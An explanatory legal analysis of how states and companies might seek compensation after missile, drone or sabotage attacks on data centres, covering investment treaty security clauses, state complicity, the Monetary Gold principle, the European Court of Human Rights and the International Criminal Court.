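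Some of the shareholders were companies in Mauritius with American investors behind them. The United States had no investment treaty with India, so those investors would have had no treaty claim without the Mauritian companies. India's treaty with Mauritius allowed any action "directed to the protection of its essential security interests". In 2016 most of the arbitrators held that this exception covered the part of the spectrum that India had reserved for military use, which they put at 60 per cent. India owed compensation only for the rest, and a later award set the sum at about $111 million plus interest.

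Deutsche Telekom held its shares through a subsidiary in Singapore and relied on India's treaty with Germany. That treaty allowed security measures only "to the extent necessary". In 2017 the arbitrators held that India had not shown that cancelling the contract was necessary, so the clause gave it no defence. Deutsche Telekom later won about $93 million plus interest. Both claims concerned India's cancellation of the same contract.

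Bahrain has a stronger clause than India had in either case. Article 14 of its treaty with the United States allows measures that a state "considers necessary" for its essential security. In its commentary, the State Department calls such measures "self-judging", although it expects each state to act in good faith. If Bahrain moved its air defences from a business district to a naval base and a missile then hit Amazon's data centre, a tribunal would be very unlikely to second-guess the decision. The clause would help Bahrain much less if an official had forgotten to pass on a warning, because that would not be a measure Bahrain considered necessary for its security. Hickey and colleagues warn companies to expect states to invoke security clauses, particularly during active hostilities.

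### Why the attacking state is usually out of reach

An investor would rather sue the state that fired the missile, because that state cannot argue that it did its best to prevent the strike. But an investment treaty normally protects only investments that a company from one member state makes in the territory of the other. South Korea and Iran have such a treaty, and an Iranian family won a case against South Korea under it in 2018. If Iranian drones hit a Korean-owned data centre in Dubai, however, the owner could not use the treaty, because it had invested in the UAE and not in Iran.

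Ukrainian companies overcame this obstacle in Crimea. When Russia took over the peninsula in 2014, they lost hotels, petrol stations, gas fields and other property, and they claimed under a 1998 treaty between Russia and Ukraine. They had invested in their own country, but the arbitrators accepted them as foreign investors, holding that Crimea counted as Russian territory under the treaty because Russia controlled it and treated it as its own. The arbitrators did not have to decide whether the annexation was lawful.

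In May 2018 a tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $159 million to Everest Estate and other owners of Crimean property. In April 2023 another tribunal awarded about $5 billion to Naftogaz, Ukraine's state energy company. Russia went to court to annul several of the Crimean awards. The Swiss Federal Tribunal rejected its challenges in cases about petrol stations in October 2018, and the Hague Court of Appeal rejected its challenge to the Naftogaz tribunal's jurisdiction in July 2022.

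In March 2021, Russia persuaded the Paris Court of Appeal to annul a $1.1 billion award to the Ukrainian bank Oschadbank. The court's reason was that the bank had invested too early for the treaty to apply, not that Crimea lay outside Russian territory. France's highest civil court overturned that decision in December 2022.

The Crimean owners won because Russia had taken charge of the place where their property stood. A strike from outside does not give the attacker that control. Iran had no police, courts or officials in Dubai when its drones hit Amazon's data centres, and it never claimed to govern the city. An investor might argue that the strike gave Iran control over the building at the moment of impact, but the territorial requirement would then mean nothing, since any attacker could meet it by hitting its target. A claim over malware has the same problem, because even an attacker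 with complete control of the servers for weeks controls machines rather than territory.

The Crimean awards could therefore help the owner of a data centre that an invading army had seized, but not an owner whose building the army had shelled from across the front line. A Ukrainian company that lost servers in a region Russia had annexed could argue that its case was like Everest's, but a company in Kyiv could not. The outcome is harder to predict for territory that is occupied but not annexed, because the arbitrators in the Crimean cases relied on Russia's claim to the territory as well as its control of it.

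The owner also has a claim if the host state itself is the attacker. If Indian agents wrecked a Mauritian-owned data centre in Mumbai, India would have directly harmed an investment on its own territory. The owner would not need to show that India failed to take reasonable care, but it would still have to prove that Indian agents were responsible.

### When a government brings the investment claim

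Investment treaties also let the two states that signed them take each other to arbitration. Under Article 10 of the treaty between the United States and Bahrain, either state can demand arbitration if diplomacy has not settled a dispute about the treaty's "interpretation or application". Each state appoints an arbitrator within two months, and the two arbitrators choose a chairman from a third country. The hearings should then end within six months.

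Such a clause would help a struck state sue its attacker only if the attacker also acted against the struck state's companies on the attacker's own territory, for example by seizing their data centres in retaliation. The dispute must be about the investment treaty, and the treaty would protect the struck state's investors only on the attacker's territory, so bombing the struck state's own soil would not breach it. If the attacker did breach the treaty, the struck state could use the clause even if the attacker had never otherwise accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction.

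The investor's home state could use the clause against the host. The United States could, for example, ask arbitrators whether the promise of full protection covers missile attacks by a third state, but it would first need to be in disagreement with Bahrain on the question. Ecuador asked a tribunal to interpret its investment treaty with the United States, but in 2012 most of the arbitrators dismissed the request because the American government had never taken an opposing position. Italy brought claims against Cuba on behalf of several Italian companies under the treaty between the two countries. The arbitrators accepted that it could do so in principle, but rejected the claims in 2008.

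Apart from investment treaties, a state has an old right to take up its company's claim against another state, which lawyers call diplomatic protection. After a strike, this could add another possible claimant. Suppose Danish agents sabotaged a Japanese-owned data centre in Dubai. The UAE has not accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction, but Japan and Denmark have both accepted it in broad terms, so Japan might be able to sue even though the UAE could not.

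Japan would have to identify a rule that protects its company. The ban on force protects the UAE's territory, so Japan would probably rely on the duties that states owe to foreigners and their property. Those duties mostly concern foreigners inside a state's own territory, and it is uncertain how far they apply to sabotage abroad.

The ownership of the data centre could also defeat the case. Barcelona Traction was a Canadian company that supplied electricity in Spain, and most of its shareholders were Belgian. After a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948, Belgium sued Spain at the ICJ on the shareholders' behalf. In 1970 the judges rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one, because the alleged injury was to the company, and in general only the state where a company is incorporated may claim for it. If a Dubai subsidiary owned the building, the right to claim would therefore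 normally belong to the UAE, and the Japanese parent's losses would not give Japan a case.

A treaty can create an exception to this rule by protecting shareholders as well as the company. The American company Raytheon owned an electronics factory in Palermo through an Italian subsidiary, Elettronica Sicula (ELSI). In 1968 the city's mayor requisitioned the factory when Raytheon was preparing to close it. The United States sued Italy at the ICJ under a 1948 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation. In 1989 the five judges hearing the case accepted that the United States could bring it, even though Italy had acted against an Italian company.

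The United States then lost on the merits by four votes to one. One of its complaints was that Italy had failed to keep the workers out. The judges replied that a promise of "constant protection and security" was not a warranty that nobody would ever occupy or disturb the property. The arbitrators in the shrimp farm case quoted this passage a year later.

The case is a useful model for sabotage in a friendly country. The United States has no investment treaty with Japan that would let a company sue, but their 1953 friendship treaty requires Japan to give American property there "the most constant protection and security" and provides for disputes to go to the ICJ. If Japanese police ignored repeated warnings and arsonists then burned down an American company's data centre in Osaka, the United States could sue Japan for failing to protect it. Russia would not be a party to that suit, even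 if it had hired the arsonists.

A state's right to protect a company does not give an international court jurisdiction over its claim. Belgium could bring its case only because it had signed a 1927 treaty with Spain that provided for judicial settlement, and the United States needed its treaty with Italy to bring its own. The United States has no comparable basis for suing Iran over Amazon's losses, since their treaty ended in 2019. It could not take that claim to an international court unless Iran consented or the two governments set up a claims body after the war.

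The convention that created ICSID bars an investor's home state from taking up a dispute that the investor has already submitted to ICSID arbitration, unless the host state ignores the award. An ICSID claim by Amazon against Bahrain would therefore stop the United States from pursuing Bahrain over the same dispute, but not from pursuing Iran. A company must normally try the courts of the state it accuses before its government may bring a claim on its behalf. The 2006 draft rules of the UN's International Law Commission would waive that requirement where the company had no relevant connection with the accused state. Amazon chose to build in Bahrain and the UAE, not in Iran, so it should not have to go through Iran's courts first.

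## Suing states that helped the attacker

If the attacking state has not accepted any international court's jurisdiction, the struck state could instead sue a state that helped with the attack and has accepted a court's jurisdiction. The United States, for example, has no declaration accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction under the optional clause, but its aircraft fly from bases in Japan and it shares an intelligence station with Australia, and both countries have broad declarations. The main obstacle is that the ICJ will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of an absent state that has not consented to its jurisdiction.

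This route offers little to the states hit in 2026, because Iran's declaration covers only immunity and the UAE and Bahrain have none.

### What counts as help, and what the helper must know

Under the general rule, a state is responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if it helps "with knowledge of the circumstances" of that act and the act would also have been wrongful had the helper committed it. This rule is Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission, a body of independent experts, adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but the ICJ held in 2007 that Article 16 reflects customary law, so the rule binds every state.

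Moynihan (2016), in *Aiding and Assisting*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, counts air bases, weapons, finance and intelligence for locating a target as aid, but not political approval. On the traditional view, a failure to act is not aid either, so a government that permitted bombers to cross its airspace would have aided the attack, but one that merely failed to stop them would not. The aid need not have been essential to the attack. The Commission's commentary is inconsistent about how much the aid must have contributed, and Moynihan favours the passage that requires a significant contribution.

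A state that helped the attacker is responsible only if the act would also have been wrongful had the helper committed it. This requirement is easy to meet if the attacker broke the ban on force, which binds all states. It is a problem if the attacker broke only a treaty of friendship and commerce with the struck state, because the helper is not a party to that treaty.

The knowledge requirement is harder to settle. Under the text of Article 16, it seems enough that the helper knew what the attacker was going to do. But the commentary adds that the helper must give the aid "with a view to facilitating" the wrongful act, which seems to require intent. A government that knew about a raid from its territory and privately opposed it would meet the first standard but perhaps not the second. An academic proposal, *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023), would extend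 the rule to a helper that "knew or should have known" the circumstances, which is further than the ICJ has gone.

The 2007 case shows how much the standard of knowledge matters. Serbia had armed and paid the Bosnian Serb forces that murdered more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. The Court drew on Article 16 when it considered whether Serbia was complicit in genocide. It found that Serbia was not, because Bosnia had not proved that Serbia's government knew of the plan when it supplied the aid. But it held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide, for which knowledge of a serious risk was enough. A claimant may therefore do better with a duty that arises from a known risk, if it can find one that covers the attack.

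### When the attacker's absence ends the case

The absent-state rule, which lawyers call the *Monetary Gold* principle, comes from a dispute over gold that German forces took from Rome in 1943. An arbitrator later found that the gold belonged to Albania, and France, Britain and the United States had to decide who should receive it. Italy claimed it as compensation because Albania had confiscated a bank with mainly Italian owners. To rule on that claim, the ICJ would first have had to decide whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not agreed to take part. In 1954 the Court declined to rule on the claim because Albania's legal interests would form "the very subject-matter of the decision", as quoted in Völkerrechtsblog's *A Complex Relationship*.

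The Court applied this rule again in 1995. Indonesia had occupied East Timor, a former Portuguese colony, and in 1989 made a treaty with Australia about the oil under the sea between them. Indonesia had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so Portugal sued Australia. The judges held, by fourteen votes to two, that they could not assess Australia's conduct without first deciding whether Indonesia had been entitled to make the treaty.

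Portugal gave two replies that a struck state would also want to use. It argued that every state must respect the right of the East Timorese to self-determination, and that Australia had violated it. The Court agreed about the duty but still required Indonesia's consent, as it later required Rwanda's. Portugal also argued that UN resolutions had already settled the legal position, so the judges could treat it as a "given". The Court found that the resolutions did not settle enough to decide the case.

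*Nauru v. Australia* shows when a case can go ahead without every state involved. Australia, New Zealand and Britain had jointly administered the island of Nauru, where phosphate mining ruined much of the land. Nauru sued only Australia, which objected that a judgment against it would in effect be a judgment against the other two. In 1992 the Court rejected this objection by nine votes to four. A ruling might have implications for New Zealand and Britain, but the Court did not need to make a finding about either of them to decide the claim against Australia. Nauru and Australia settled the following year.

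The Court took the same approach in 2005 to Ugandan troops who had fought Rwandan troops in the Congolese city of Kisangani, ruling on Uganda's conduct even though Rwanda was not a party to the case. So a case can proceed without a joint wrongdoer, but not without the main wrongdoer if the respondent's guilt depends on the main wrongdoer's.

A state is responsible under Article 16 only if the state it helped acted unlawfully. The Commission therefore acknowledged in its commentary that the Monetary Gold principle, which stops the Court from deciding a case that requires it to first judge an absent state's conduct, "may well apply" to such claims. Some scholars would abolish the principle, including Zachary Mollengarden and Noam Zamir, who say that it conflicts with the Court's own Statute. D'Argent defends it against them in *The Monetary Gold Principle*. Mollengarden and Zamir have a point,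 since under the Statute a judgment binds only the parties. But the Court has kept the principle for seventy years, so a struck state should plan for it to apply.

### Yugoslavia's ten cases against NATO members

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 over its treatment of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. On 29 April, Yugoslavia filed separate cases against ten NATO members, accusing each of taking part in the bombing. It relied on the Genocide Convention against all ten, and had deposited an optional-clause declaration a few days before filing.

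| Respondent | Other basis for jurisdiction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Netherlands | Optional clause; treaties from 1930 and 1931 on settling disputes | Failed in 2004 |
| Canada, Portugal, United Kingdom | Optional clause | Failed in 2004 |
| France, Germany, Italy | An invitation to consent | Failed in 2004 |
| Spain | Optional clause | Removed in June 1999 |
| United States | An invitation to consent | Removed in June 1999 |

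On 2 June 1999 the Court refused to order a halt to the bombing in any of Yugoslavia's cases against NATO members. It removed the cases against the United States and Spain from its list because it manifestly lacked jurisdiction. Both countries had reservations to the clause of the Genocide Convention that lets the Court hear disputes. The United States had no declaration in force accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, and Spain's declaration excluded cases brought by states that had accepted it less than twelve months before filing.

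The other eight cases continued, but they already looked weak. Yugoslavia had limited its declaration to disputes arising after 25 April, probably to keep out claims about the earlier Balkan wars. The judges thought the dispute had arisen when the bombing began in March, and the respondents could rely on Yugoslavia's own time limit. The judges also saw no sign of the intent that genocide requires in the bombing.

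In December 2004 the Court dismissed all eight cases for a different reason. Yugoslavia had broken up in the early 1990s, and the remaining state, Serbia and Montenegro, did not join the UN as a new member until November 2000. The judges held that it had not been a party to the Court's Statute when it sued, so it had no access to the Court. The decision was unanimous, but seven judges objected to the reasoning, partly because it cast doubt on Bosnia's pending genocide case against the same country.

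That problem is unlikely to arise again except for Taiwan, since nearly every other potential victim belongs to the UN. The time limit matters more for future cases, because a government that accepts the Court's jurisdiction in the middle of a bombing campaign could easily repeat the mistake. Some respondents also argued that the Court could not judge them without the United States, which flew most of the missions, but the Court never ruled on this. Yugoslavia could have given a fair answer by citing the Nauru case, because it accused each country of its own bombing and not just of helping the Americans.

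### Nicaragua's case against Germany

The most important test of the absent-state rule in a case about military aid is Nicaragua's pending suit against Germany, filed on 1 March 2024, over arms supplied to Israel during the war in Gaza. Germany has accepted the Court's general jurisdiction under the optional clause, but Israel has not. Nicaragua relied on that clause and the Genocide Convention, and asked for an immediate order to stop the supplies.

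The ICJ refused the request on 30 April 2024 by fifteen votes to one. In its order, *Alleged Breaches of Certain International Obligations* (2024), the Court noted that Germany checks each export licence for a clear risk of genocide or other grave crimes. The value of new licences for Israel had also fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. The judges reminded all states of their duties when they send arms to a party to a conflict. They also refused Germany's request to strike out the case, because the Court did not manifestly lack jurisdiction.

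On 21 October 2025, Germany filed preliminary objections (arguments that the Court cannot hear the case). *Nicaragua v. Germany before the ICJ* (2026), a guide from Law for Palestine, an advocacy group that favours the claim, lists four. Germany says that no dispute existed when Nicaragua sued, that some claims fall outside the period its declaration covers, that the Court has no jurisdiction over the claims about racial discrimination, and that Israel's absence bars the case. The list does not include Germany's reservation about military deployments, which suggests that a claim about exporting weapons is safer to bring than one about lending a base.

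The judges heard the objections from 7 to 10 September 2026. On the first objection, Germany complained that it was sued only 17 days after receiving Nicaragua's note. One of its lawyers added that Nicaragua had sent its formal notice from a Yahoo address to a general inbox (Dino 2026, *Germany urges International Court of Justice to throw out Nicaragua genocide case*). To avoid a similar complaint, a state whose AI facility has been struck should send its accusation through an embassy.

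Germany had set out its argument on Israel's absence in 2024. Its barrister called Israel's alleged crimes the "essential bedrock" of the case (Wordsworth, 2024, *The absence of prima facie jurisdiction*). He argued that Nicaragua could not avoid the problem by asking only about a risk of such crimes, since the judges would still have to assess Israel's conduct first. He quoted the 2007 judgment, under which a state breaks its duty to prevent genocide "only if genocide was actually committed". He also said the case would be unfair to Israel, which could intervene as a party only if Nicaragua and Germany both agreed. At the September hearing, Germany warned that ruling on an absent country's conduct would set a "dangerous" precedent, according to JURIST's *Germany denies breaching international obligations by supplying weapons to Israel* (2026).

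Nicaragua's lawyer Alain Pellet replied on 8 September that Nicaragua was asking for a judgment about Germany's own duties, and that a serious risk is enough to trigger a duty to prevent genocide or to ensure respect for the laws of war (United Nations, 2026). If the judges did need findings about Israel, he argued, they could rely on the violations the Court had already found in its advisory opinions of 2004, 2024 and 2025. Nicaragua's agent added that his government would not oppose an appropriate attempt by Israel to join the case.

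Germany has the better argument on genocide. A risk of genocide may be enough to start the duty to prevent it, but under the sentence Wordsworth quoted, a state breaches that duty only if genocide is actually committed, and no international court has found that Israel committed it. The same applies to aid under Article 16. Nicaragua's case is stronger where the Court has already ruled, as it did in 2024 when it found Israel's occupation unlawful. Portugal's similar argument failed in 1995, but Portugal relied only on resolutions by political bodies, while Nicaragua can rely on the Court's own opinions. The judges might therefore let part of the case continue.

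Outside commentators are divided too. Judge Al-Khasawneh, Nicaragua's appointee and the only dissenter in 2024, wrote in his ICJ opinion that the principle did not apply. University of Birmingham's *The indispensable party doctrine resurfaces in Nicaragua v Germany* points out that Italy wanted redress for a wrong Albania had done to Italy, while Nicaragua does not claim that Israel wronged Nicaragua. That distinction would not help a state whose data centre was bombed, because that state, like Italy, would be complaining of a wrong done to itself.

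The Court has not yet ruled in *Nicaragua v. Germany*. Talmon (2025) expected it to decide on the objections in the first half of 2027 and, if the case goes ahead, to give a final judgment around 2030.

### A raid from Okinawa

Suppose that a Chinese company trains AI models in a data centre near Phnom Penh, and American aircraft from Kadena, a US air base on the Japanese island of Okinawa, destroy it. The United States says that the models were running cyberattacks on American power stations and that it acted in self-defence. Cambodia cannot sue the United States under the optional clause. But it accepted the Court's general jurisdiction in 1957, Japan has a broad declaration, and neither excludes military operations. (A base in Germany would be a worse prospect, because Germany excludes disputes over the military use of its territory.)

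Cambodia's most obvious claim is that Japan aided an unlawful attack. This would probably fail under the absent-state rule, because the judges would first have to reject the American plea of self-defence. Cambodia could instead cite the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, which includes letting another state use one's territory for aggression against a third state. Japan would then be accused of its own offence, but the judges would still have to find that the United States had committed aggression, so the same objection applies.

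The most promising precedent is *Corfu Channel*. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain said that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Albania accepted the Court's jurisdiction after the incident. The Court found no proof of who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The Court said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

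Cambodia would have to prove that Japan knew about the raid. In 1949 the judges refused to infer knowledge from Albania's control of its waters alone. But they let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, including Albania's close watch on the channel, because a victim cannot search another country's territory. Here the best evidence would be a 1960 agreement that requires the United States to consult Japan before launching combat operations from Japanese bases, unless they are in Japan's defence. Japan would have known about the raid if the Americans had consulted it. Otherwise it could claim it had not known about the first raid, but it could hardly claim that about a second raid a week later.

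Even if Cambodia proves that Japan knew, the American plea of self-defence remains a problem. Japan would say that the raid violated Cambodia's rights only if it was not self-defence, and that the Court cannot decide this without the United States. This objection is strong. Nobody argued in *Corfu Channel* in 1949 that the mines were lawful, so the case is more useful after covert sabotage than after an overt air strike.

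Suppose a team in Norway launches small drones at a data centre across the Swedish border. No government admits to hiring the team, and Norwegian police watched the team prepare and did not intervene. Sweden could sue Norway without saying who paid for the attack, and no state outside the case would be defending the attack as lawful. Even if Sweden suspected Russia, it would do better to leave Russia out of its pleadings.

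In the Okinawa scenario, at least two claims against Japan could avoid a ruling on the United States. One is that Japan failed to warn Cambodia. The Court based Albania's duty to warn partly on "elementary considerations of humanity", which apply whether or not the explosion is lawful. No court has required a government to warn the target of an ally's air raid, and Japan would call the idea absurd. A successful claim would cover only harm that a warning could have prevented. That would exclude the building, but might include the deaths of night-shift staff and perhaps the loss of a trained model that the company could have copied elsewhere in an hour.

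Cambodia could bring the second claim only if Japan did more than lend the base. If Japanese tanker aircraft refuelled the bombers, or Japanese officers helped to guide the missiles, Cambodia could argue that Japan had itself used force. The judges could then treat Japan as a joint wrongdoer, as they treated Australia over Nauru and Uganda over Kisangani. Japan would probably argue that it was helping the United States resist an armed attack. That defence would depend largely on what Cambodia had done, which the judges could examine because Cambodia would be a party to the case. It is uncertain whether refuelling counts as a use of force. In 1986 the Court held that arming and training the Contras did, but that funding them did not.

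A state that sold the attacker the missiles would face a different claim. The Arms Trade Treaty requires its members to assess, before they approve an export, whether the buyer might use the weapons for serious violations of the laws of war. A government that approved the sale without this assessment would breach the treaty when it signed the licence, whatever the buyer did afterwards. If the seller and the state suing it had both joined the treaty, the Court could rule on this breach without judging the buyer. The suing state would find it much harder to show that a proper assessment would have stopped the sale and saved the data centre.

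Cambodia could also try to get a ruling on the raid before suing Japan. The United States would veto a condemnation by the Security Council, but it has no veto in the General Assembly, which could ask the Court for an advisory opinion on whether the raid was lawful. The judges might decline if they thought the request was a way around the need for consent. If they found the raid unlawful, Cambodia could sue Japan for aiding it and present that finding as already settled, as Pellet has done with the opinions on Israel.

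A claimant that wins its case against a state that aided the attacker may still recover little. Moynihan notes that the helper is responsible for its assistance, not for the attack itself, and only to the extent that the assistance contributed to the damage. Japan would argue that its help contributed little because the aircraft could have flown from Guam instead.

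## The European Court of Human Rights and the International Criminal Court

A state that joins the European Convention on Human Rights agrees in advance that other members and private victims may sue it in the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. It cannot exclude claims about its armed forces the way India does at the ICJ. Turkey tried to accept only claims about its own territory, but in 1995 the court struck out that limit and held Turkey to the rest of its acceptance. However, the Convention may not protect people and property that a member attacks abroad, for example with a missile.

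The International Criminal Court tries people, not states, so it cannot order the attacking state to pay for a data centre.

### Claims by states and companies in Strasbourg

According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Q&A* (2025), any person, company or non-governmental organisation can bring a claim against a member of the Convention, and one member can sue another. A private claimant's nationality does not matter. If British agents wrecked an American company's data centre near Dublin, the company could apply to the Court even though the United States is not a party to the Convention. Ireland could also sue Britain there, but not under the optional clause, because Britain excludes disputes with former Commonwealth members.

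The company would rely on the Convention's first protocol, which gives "every natural or legal person" a right to the peaceful enjoyment of possessions. Even a state-owned company can use it if it runs as an ordinary business. Iran's national shipping line, for example, won a property claim against Turkey in 2007. But a Ukrainian lottery company's property claim failed in a 2025 case that the Council of Europe's *Case Law of the European Court of Human Rights* (2026) summarises. The company complained that sanctions had frozen its assets. The judges found that Ukraine had given it no effective remedy but had not breached its property right.

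A private claimant must first try any effective remedy in the accused state's own courts, and then has four months to apply to Strasbourg.

The Convention binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, including Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, the Nordic countries, Turkey and Ukraine, but not the United States, China, Israel, Iran or the Gulf states. The Council expelled Russia in March 2022, and Russia remains answerable only for what it did before 16 September that year. A company that lost servers to a Russian missile in 2026 therefore has no claim, and one that lost them in August 2022 is almost certainly too late unless it has already applied.

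### Whether a missile brings its target under the attacker's authority

Article 1 of the Convention requires each member to secure the rights of everyone "within their jurisdiction". Jurisdiction here means a state's authority over a person or place, not a court's power to decide a case. A state clearly has authority over its own territory and over foreign territory that its army controls. The European Court has changed its position on whether a state also has authority over people it bombs from a distance.

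The European Court of Human Rights first refused to extend the Convention that far in a case about a communications building. Just after 2 a.m. on 23 April 1999, a missile from a NATO aircraft hit the headquarters of Serbia's state broadcaster in Belgrade, killing 16 people and destroying the master control room. Relatives of four of the dead and one survivor brought a claim against the 17 NATO members bound by the Convention. According to the extracts in the ICRC's *ECHR, Bankovic and Others v. Belgium and 16 Other States*, they argued that precision weapons now let a state control what happens on the ground without sending troops, so its duties should match the degree of control it has.

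In December 2001 the judges unanimously refused to hear the case, known as *Banković*. They said the applicants' argument would place anyone harmed by a member's act, anywhere in the world, under that member's authority. They also held that a state's duties under the Convention could not be "divided and tailored" to fit a particular act. The court abandoned the second reason in 2011, in a case about Iraqis killed during British security operations in Basra, but it has never overruled the decision on the air strike.

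Twenty years after *Banković*, the court again declined to rule on attacks carried out from a distance. In *Georgia v. Russia (II)*, decided in January 2021, Georgia complained about Russian bombing and shelling during the five-day war of August 2008. The judges held by eleven votes to six that Russia had no authority over the people it attacked in those five days, because armies were fighting for control "in a context of chaos". Russia did have authority once the fighting stopped and its troops held the ground. *Article 1*, a list of the court's cases, shows that in 2023 the court also rejected complaints against both Armenia and Azerbaijan about attacks across the front line in their "Four-Day War".

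The European Court of Human Rights took a different view of Russia's attacks on Ukraine in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, decided on 9 July 2025. It held that people hit by Russian attacks between 2014 and 16 September 2022 had been under Russia's authority, even in places Russia's army did not control. The court found that Russia had planned the attacks strategically, which was "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos", and had used them to take and keep Ukrainian territory. It also found that the attacks had breached the right to property as well as the right to life, which gave owners of buildings destroyed from a distance a ruling to rely on for the first time.

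The scope of that ruling is disputed. *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (Khachatryan, 2025) concludes that launching "sustained, organized attacks" is now enough to bring the victims under the Convention. It also recounts that Britain and France had urged the judges to require control of territory or physical custody. Their position matters because they are the strongest military powers in Europe that the Convention still binds.

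Khachatryan's reading is probably too broad. The judges relied on Russia's aim of taking territory as well as on its planning, and a government that bombs a data centre to slow a rival's AI programme is not trying to take territory.

A decision three months later, *Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025), also points to a narrower reading. An Iskander missile had killed the Dutch cameraman Stan Storimans in the Georgian town of Gori in August 2008. The Dutch government argued that there had been no chaos in Gori or at the launch site, which it said must have been in Russia. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless held that it could not hear the complaint about the strike itself. It had already decided in 2021 that Russia lacked jurisdiction during the five days of fighting, and its ruling on Ukraine rested on evidence about "a distinct armed conflict".

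A single strike in peacetime fits neither the Georgian nor the Ukrainian precedent, because it involves no battle for territory and no attempt at conquest. Suppose a British missile destroyed a data centre in Norway after months of planning. The owner could argue that the attack was not chaotic. Britain would reply that *Banković* also concerned a planned missile strike on a chosen building. Britain would be more likely to win than the owner if the case concerned only one missile. A long campaign against Norwegian data centres would be harder to distinguish from Ukraine's case, especially if Britain used it to force Norway to obey British orders.

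If the strike killed someone, the family might at least win a ruling that the state failed to investigate properly. Storimans's relatives and two wounded colleagues won such a ruling because Russia had taken no meaningful steps to find out what happened. They received €30,000 in total, and nothing for lost earnings. In 2021 the European Court accepted that Germany had a duty to investigate civilian deaths from an air strike one of its officers had ordered in Afghanistan, but found that it had done so properly. This duty is part of the right to life, so it would not help the owner of a server hall that had nobody inside.

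### Saboteurs and malware

Victims are more likely to come under the Convention when a state's agents attack them in person than when a missile hits them. In 2021 the court held Russia responsible for poisoning the former intelligence officer Alexander Litvinenko in London. In June 2026 it held Azerbaijan responsible for torturing and killing a wounded serviceman, even though Azerbaijan did not control the area, according to SUD.UA's *The state is responsible for the actions of its servicemen* (2026). Five days later it held Russia responsible for torturing Georgian soldiers captured in 2008 and killing three of them. 1TV's *GYLA* (2026) reports that the applicants' lawyers called this a major precedent because the soldiers were captured during the five days in which the court had previously found that Russia had no authority.

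All three cases depended on control over a person, or over the place where captors held him. If saboteurs tied up a night guard before burning the servers, the guard would therefore have a good claim, but the company that owned the servers might not. The presence of a state's agents is not enough by itself. According to the Council of Europe digest, the court held in October 2025 that Iraqis caught up in a search and arrest operation near Basra had not been under Denmark's authority, even though Danish soldiers took part.

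If the attack used malware, the company could try arguing that the attacking state exercised its authority from its own territory. In 2024 the judges accepted that Italy had to answer for a confiscation order against a bronze statue in the Getty museum in California. The same year they accepted that France had authority over users of the EncroChat phone network, including some in Britain, when French investigators remotely retrieved their data. If a British intelligence officer in Cheltenham wiped a Norwegian company's servers, the company could argue that Britain had likewise exercised authority over its property from British territory.

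No court has ruled on this argument. Britain would point out that Italy and France had used legal procedures, while sabotage involves none. It could add that the applicants in *Banković* had also relied, without success, on decisions that NATO governments took at home. Still, the owner would have a somewhat better case over malware than over a missile, because the judges have already accepted that a state can exercise authority over someone's data from across a border.

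### What the International Criminal Court could try

Under its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court can try a person for a war crime if either the crime took place on a member's territory or the accused is a member's national. If an Iranian officer ordered a missile strike on a data centre in Germany, the court could try him because Germany is a member, even though Iran is not. The same would apply to malware sent from Iran, because part of the crime would take place in Germany.

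The United States objects to the International Criminal Court trying nationals of non-member states. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two Weeks in Review* (2026) summarises the international lawyer Marc Weller's reply that a state may already try foreigners for crimes on its territory, so a group of states may pass that power to a shared court. Weller has the better argument on war crimes, since Germany would not need Iran's consent to try the officer in a German court. On 9 October 2026 the United States put the court itself on its sanctions list, with a 180-day licence for transactions needed to keep it running, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026).

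None of the Gulf states that host large data centres is a member:

| States | Members of the International Criminal Court? |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom, France, Germany, Netherlands, Ireland | Yes |
| Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Sweden | Yes |
| Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia | Yes |
| United States, China, Russia, Israel, India | No |
| Singapore, Taiwan | No |
| UAE, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Oman | No |
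| Iran | No |

A non-member can accept the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over a particular situation by lodging a declaration, which can cover past events. Ukraine did this in 2014 and 2015, a decade before it became a member. The UAE could accept jurisdiction over the drone strikes of March 2026, and the prosecutor could then ask the judges for permission to investigate. The Zoryan Institute's *Rubio's threat to dismantle the International Criminal Court is doomed to fail* points out that Iran could also accept jurisdiction over the attacks on its civilian sites.

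Such a declaration is risky for a government because it cannot be limited to the enemy's crimes. If Iran accepted jurisdiction for the whole war so that the prosecutor could examine the strike on Sharif University, the prosecutor could probably also examine the actions of the Iranian officers who sent drones to Dubai. The UN Security Council can refer a situation without the consent of the states involved, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto a referral.

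To convict someone of attacking a data centre as a civilian object, the prosecutor would have to prove that:

- the accused directed an attack at it;
- it was not a military objective;
- the accused meant to attack a civilian object;
- the attack was connected with an international armed conflict, and the accused knew the facts that made it one.

The second and third requirements would usually be the hardest to meet. A data centre becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The officers who attacked the Amazon sites would say that the servers supported enemy forces. Even if they were right, the prosecutor could still charge them with launching an attack they knew would cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage they expected. That harm could include the loss of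 banking or hospital systems, although no court has decided how much such losses count.

Covert sabotage in peacetime would not normally be a war crime, because it is not part of an armed conflict. But many international lawyers think an open missile strike by one state on another starts an armed conflict by itself, even if the other state never fires back.

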